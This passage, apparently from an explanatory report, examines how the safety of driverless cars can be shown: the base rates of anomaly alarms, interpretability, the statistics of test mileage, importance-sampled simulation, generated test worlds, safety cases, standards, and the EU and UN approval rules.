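When only 1 alarm in 106 is real, a response is worthwhile only if it does at least 105 times as much good in an unfamiliar scene as harm in an ordinary one. Slowing down gently could meet that condition. Dropping from 54 to 45 kilometres per hour for 150 metres adds two seconds to the trip, or about seven seconds per hour of driving if false alarms come every 17 minutes. Assuming a half-second delay and firm braking, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 26 metres to 19.

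An emergency stop every 17 minutes would be intolerable and would make rear-end collisions more likely. Being too slow to brake is also dangerous, as the one-second braking delay in Uber's fatal crash shows.

A car with a driver can ask them to take over. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that the whole handover usually lasts only a few seconds. A driver who has had 100 unnecessary requests may well respond slowly to the next one. A car without a driver can call remote assistance or stop, but stopping in a live motorway lane may be more dangerous than continuing slowly.

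The car can also hand control to a simpler planner. *Drive the Thoughts* describes monitors that compare the planned path with the likely movements of other road users and switch to a fallback controller if the two conflict. Such a check responds to the danger whether or not the scene is unfamiliar. Motional's emergency brake worked in much the same way, and it stopped the car for the cyclist without any information about why the planner had failed.

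Alarms that are too unreliable to trigger braking can still be useful to engineers. Someone reviewing random clips would find one unfamiliar scene in 10,000, compared with one in 106 among clips that triggered the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for gradual changes in the data as well as single odd inputs. The base rate matters much less for detecting gradual changes. A fleet that normally produces about 10 alarms per 1,000 scenes would produce about 57 in a district where 1 scene in 20 is unfamiliar, and the company could restrict driving there before anyone knew which alarms were real.

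### Has interpretability predicted an unknown fault?

Interpretability has mostly helped explain faults that people had already noticed. The car had been stopping beside the cone for no good reason before anyone looked at the screen, and Gagvani and colleagues chose in advance to study traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians.

The cyclist example comes closer to predicting a failure, because the car's behaviour looked safe. Motzkus and Bernhard found something similar in iPAD, where removing the rear camera's images left the features unchanged. This suggests that the model had never learned to use that camera. A car with this weakness might change lanes in front of a fast vehicle coming up from behind, though nobody has shown that it does.

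Both faults involved an input that the planner didn't use, which is probably the easiest kind to find. Blanking the rear camera and watching the planned path could have revealed one, and reading the planner's list of inputs would have revealed the other. A fault involving a fallen motorcyclist is harder to find. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns that recur in the scenes it learns from, so if those scenes contain no fallen riders, it is unlikely to produce a feature for them. An engineer would have to think of fallen riders to notice that the feature was missing.

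The "car ahead" feature is more likely to yield a real prediction. If it does raise the traffic-light score, GTRS should be more likely to run a red light when the road in front is empty. Engineers can record that prediction before testing it. If a series of such predictions about failures nobody had seen on the road came true, that would be strong evidence against the claim that learned rules can't be read. So far, researchers have produced a few promising leads of this kind, but not a series of confirmed predictions.

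## Can testing establish safety in situations nobody has tried?

Engineers can't yet find most of a network's faults by looking inside it, so companies rely mainly on tests to show that a driverless car is safe. The simplest test is to count what goes wrong while the car drives.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car causes $\lambda$ deaths per mile on average. If deaths are independent of each other, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

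$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

A company with a clean record wants to rule out a death rate of $\lambda$ or more with 95 percent confidence. To do so, it has to drive far enough that a car with that rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}.$$

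In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car that is exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, and one that is ten times safer has a 74 percent chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that do have failures:

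| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the fatality rate for human drivers were fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

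Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles without a driver, so a large fleet can cover the distances needed to measure injury rates. But Waymo covered those miles by putting its cars into service. Kalra and Paddock's main point, that a company can't collect this evidence before release, still holds.

### Updates, new cities and rare scenes

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out (quoted on a mailing list by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Self-driving companies change both all the time.

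Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles between software updates. If nobody dies in that time, the company can rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. To count the miles driven on older versions too, it has to argue that the updates made nothing worse, but an update set off Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company can run the new software on old recordings, but this tests only the scenes it has recorded and thinks to check.

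Moving a self-driving car to a new city changes how often it encounters each kind of scene. Suppose a certain scene occurs once in 10 million miles and the car kills someone in one of every 1,000 such encounters. That adds 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, which nobody would notice. In a city where the scene occurs once in 100,000 miles, it adds one death per 100 million miles, nearly as many as human drivers cause in total.

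The clean record also provides very little evidence about the risk in that scene. The fleet would have met it about 27 times in 275 million miles, and 27 encounters without a death rule out only a risk above about 10 percent per encounter.

### Testing a list of scenarios

Testers can stage a scene on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to turn up. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, compared this to the human driving test. Passing doesn't prove that someone will drive safely, but the authorities accept it as enough for a licence. An examiner can reasonably assume that a teenager who stops for a pedestrian will also stop for one carrying a ladder, but it is uncertain whether a learned system would.

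The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, contains a minimum list of scenarios. At up to 60 kilometres per hour, for example, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must at least cut its speed at impact by 20 kilometres per hour. When another vehicle pulls into its lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

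$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most cars), $\rho$ the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 50 kilometres per hour, this comes to 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres.

Tests like this are clear and repeatable, and a car that fails one has an obvious problem. But the number of possible tests is enormous. If engineers describe scenes by 20 features, such as weather, road layout and the nearest road user, and each feature has five values, there are 95 trillion combinations. A computer running a million tests a second would need three years to try them all. Engineers can cover every pair of values in a few dozen tests, but they may then miss failures that occur only with a particular combination of three values.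 Koopman's example of a worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably one of these failures.

Completing all 95 trillion tests wouldn't show that the 20 features were the right ones. PlanT 2.0, one of the planners in the Fail2Drive experiment, would have passed a test called "roadworks" and then failed completely once the researchers removed the cones. Coverage figures have the same weakness, because they measure how much of the engineers' own description the tests cover. The EU rules require manufacturers to add scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" using recorded data and expert knowledge, neither of which helps with a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined.

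### Making rare events frequent

A simulator can produce dangerous events far more often than they occur on the road, which distorts the crash rate. Testers correct for this with a method called importance sampling. They give each simulated drive $x_i$ a weight equal to its natural probability, $p(x_i)$, divided by its probability in the simulator, $q(x_i)$:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

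where $N$ is the number of drives and $c_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one drive out of 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2 percent of those cases. The true rate is one such crash in 5 million drives, so seeing 100 of them would take about 500 million ordinary drives. Testers instead make the pedestrian step out in half of all simulated drives. Each drive in which this happens gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. In 10,000 drives, the pedestrian steps out 5,000 times and the car crashes 100 times. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, which matches the true rate of one in 5 million but takes 50,000 times fewer drives.

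A risk estimate from simulation is only as accurate as the probabilities it assumes for events in real driving. If it assumes that pedestrians step out in one drive out of 100,000, but the true rate is one in 20,000, the estimate is five times too low, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

A subtler error occurs when testers make the wrong events more frequent. Suppose they concentrate on vans and so make children on scooters 100 times rarer than on real roads, with one appearing in every million simulated drives. Ten thousand drives will almost certainly include no such child, so the estimate will look precise but omit that danger entirely. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore treats the choice of simulated probabilities as the critical step. It describes a way to mix several distributions so that the samples cover the most likely scenario in each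 separate region of danger, although testers must find those regions first.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to choose dangerous manoeuvres. Most moments in traffic are harmless and contain no information about how to cause a crash, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives the example of another driver running a red light. The researchers then drove a real automated car among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks. They reported that testing went 1,000 to 100,000 times faster with no bias in the estimate. At that rate, 2,750 to 275,000 miles of testing would replace 275 million.

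"No bias" here means only that the weighted result agrees with what ordinary driving in the same model of traffic would give, whether or not that model is right. The dangers in this experiment were manoeuvres by other road users, so the method could find a bad response to a car cutting in but not a failure to recognise floodwater.

### Generated test worlds

Newer simulators can generate strange scenes as well as strange manoeuvres. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

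Engineers can control the model by writing prompts, by placing road users and changing the road layout, or by choosing a different path for the car. The last option lets them simulate how a recorded drive would have gone if the car had driven more confidently instead of giving way. The model produces camera images and lidar points, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would pick up.

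This weakens the objection that testers can only use scenes from their own recordings. But the simulator is a learned model, and it may be least reliable in the unfamiliar scenes it is meant to test. Further training taught it to generate lidar points using what it had learned from 2D video. For a common object such as a parked car, Waymo can compare the result with millions of real scans. It presumably has few scans of flooded streets and none of elephants on the road. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, so a simulator that renders a flood as a solid surface would give the car an easier test than a real flood does.

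Generating a scene also doesn't reveal how often it occurs in real driving. A prompt can produce a thousand tornado scenes, but it gives no value of $p$ to weight them by. Tests on these scenes can show that a car can fail in a particular way, but not how much that failure adds to its overall risk.

Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely failures in its generated worlds match failures on the road. Companies could measure this by recreating real incidents in the simulator, such as the entries into closed freeway lanes, and running the same version of the software to see whether it makes the same mistake. If it did so in 20 out of 20 cases, they could be 95 percent confident that the simulator reproduces at least 86 percent of such incidents. They could also take failures that first appeared in simulation and stage them on a test track.

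Neither check covers the worst case, in which the car copes in simulation but fails on the road in a scene that has never caused an incident. A simulator and a driving network that learned from the same recordings could easily both be wrong about such a scene.

### When to stop testing

Testers can learn something about hazards they haven't met from how often new ones turn up. If events that weren't on the engineers' list of hazards keep occurring at the same rate, whether or not they do harm, the list is far from complete.

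This suggests a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose a company will accept 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles from hazards it doesn't know about, and believes that one surprise in 1,000 kills someone. It can then accept at most one surprise per million miles. By the formula for clean records, 3 million miles without a surprise would establish with 95 percent confidence that the rate is within that limit, while proving the death rate directly would take 3 billion miles.

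The thousandfold saving comes entirely from the belief that one surprise in 1,000 is fatal. The company can estimate that share from past surprises, but future ones may be fatal more often. If one in 50 is fatal, the risk is 20 times what the company accepted.

The rule also works only if people notice surprises that cause no crash. Waymo's engineers, for example, missed the first school bus violation at the time. A company that missed half its surprises would stop testing too early. If it looked harder, its recorded surprise rate would rise even though its cars were no more dangerous, so managers judged on that rate have a reason not to look for surprises.

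If the surprises come from a long tail of rare situations, fixing them may hardly lower the rate. The rule is still useful then, because it shows that the company can't reach the target by testing.

### Safety cases and standards

No single test establishes safety in untried situations, so companies combine their evidence in a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that a vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

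One claim might be that the car won't drive into deep water. The argument could divide this into three parts: the car detects standing water, it stops when it can't tell how deep the water is, and it stays off roads that are likely to flood. Each part needs its own evidence, such as track tests with a water-filled trough or a record of how well flood forecasts have worked. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the water but didn't stop. Even good evidence that it could detect water wouldn't have shown that it would stop, so dividing the claim is useful because somebody then has to ask for evidence of the second part.

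A safety case can leave out a hazard, and the company that writes it wants it to succeed. Independent reviewers can challenge the argument, but they will notice the omission only if they think of the hazard themselves. The case can be stronger where it argues about hazards in general, for instance that a separate emergency brake stops the car for any solid obstacle, regardless of what the planner has learned.

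Three standards guide this work, and each deals with a different part of it.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as when a working detector fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the car or restrict where it drives so that the ones they find are no longer hazardous. They have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) explains that the four-part model is meant to help engineers reason about completeness. The model doesn't measure how large the unknown group is.

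UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and how the company operates it, but does not set a driving test that the car must pass. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address. It also requires indicators that show whether the case's claims remain true once the cars are in service.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to the learned components. Developers who follow it state safety requirements for these components, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the components after release. A developer would have to explain, for example, why the data contain enough people lying down, but someone would first have to think of that case.

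### What regulators require

The EU requires driverless systems to be approved before they go on sale. Authorities check the scenarios, audit the manufacturer's safety management, run their own tests, assess whether the simulations are credible and require reports on cars in service. The rules define unreasonable risk as more risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. They suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can use another measure if it can justify the choice. Proving by driving alone that a system meets the target would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 mph. In 2026, the European Commission amended the rules as a step towards approving cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers.

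In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the car in service.

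The rules consist of two texts. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries consider adopting into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but under a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185. It is therefore not yet in force in December 2026, and will fail only if more than a fifth of the countries object.

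The draft Global Technical Regulation and Regulation 185 both rely on the safety case more than on pass-or-fail tests, according to Japan's delegate in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft, only general rules, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* says assessors applying Regulation 185 must check that the tests give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". The manufacturer proposes how to measure coverage and what target to meet. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, since the passages it quotes count real-world tests alongside simulation and track tests.

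How strict the rules are in practice will depend on the assessors. In the autumn, the UN working group was still refining its guidance on interpreting them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

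GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's delegate told the working group her country was basing its national regulation on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited opinions on the UN draft, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country won't copy it into its own rules. American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, through recalls and, in California, by barring cars from certain roads.

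### Average risk, known hazards and unknown hazards

Testing can measure the average risk of a large fleet, but mostly after release. In the meantime, companies can limit the harm by starting with a small fleet and tracking injuries, which are much more common than deaths. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles. A fleet twice as dangerous would have about 75, and that difference would be clear long before anyone could measure the fleet's death rate. Injury counts could still miss a rare fault that rarely hurts anyone but is fatal when it does.

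Tests before release can show a lot about how a car handles known hazards. If a car responds correctly to a stopped school bus in 3,000 independent and realistic trials, its failure rate in such scenes is probably below 0.1 percent. The trials have to vary in the ways that matter to the network, including light, traffic and the position of the bus, because 3,000 copies of one scene would provide little more evidence than a single trial. The company also has to repeat the trials after every update.

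Unknown hazards are much harder to test, but testers can approximate them with scenes the developers haven't seen. A separate team could invent 50 kinds of scene, hide them from the developers and run them after the car was finished. If the car handled 45, the developers could estimate that it copes with about 90 percent of the kinds they hadn't prepared for, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 78 to 97 percent. However, real roads may produce more extreme situations than the team imagines. The team could also use each scene only once, because it stops being an unknown hazard when the developers see it.
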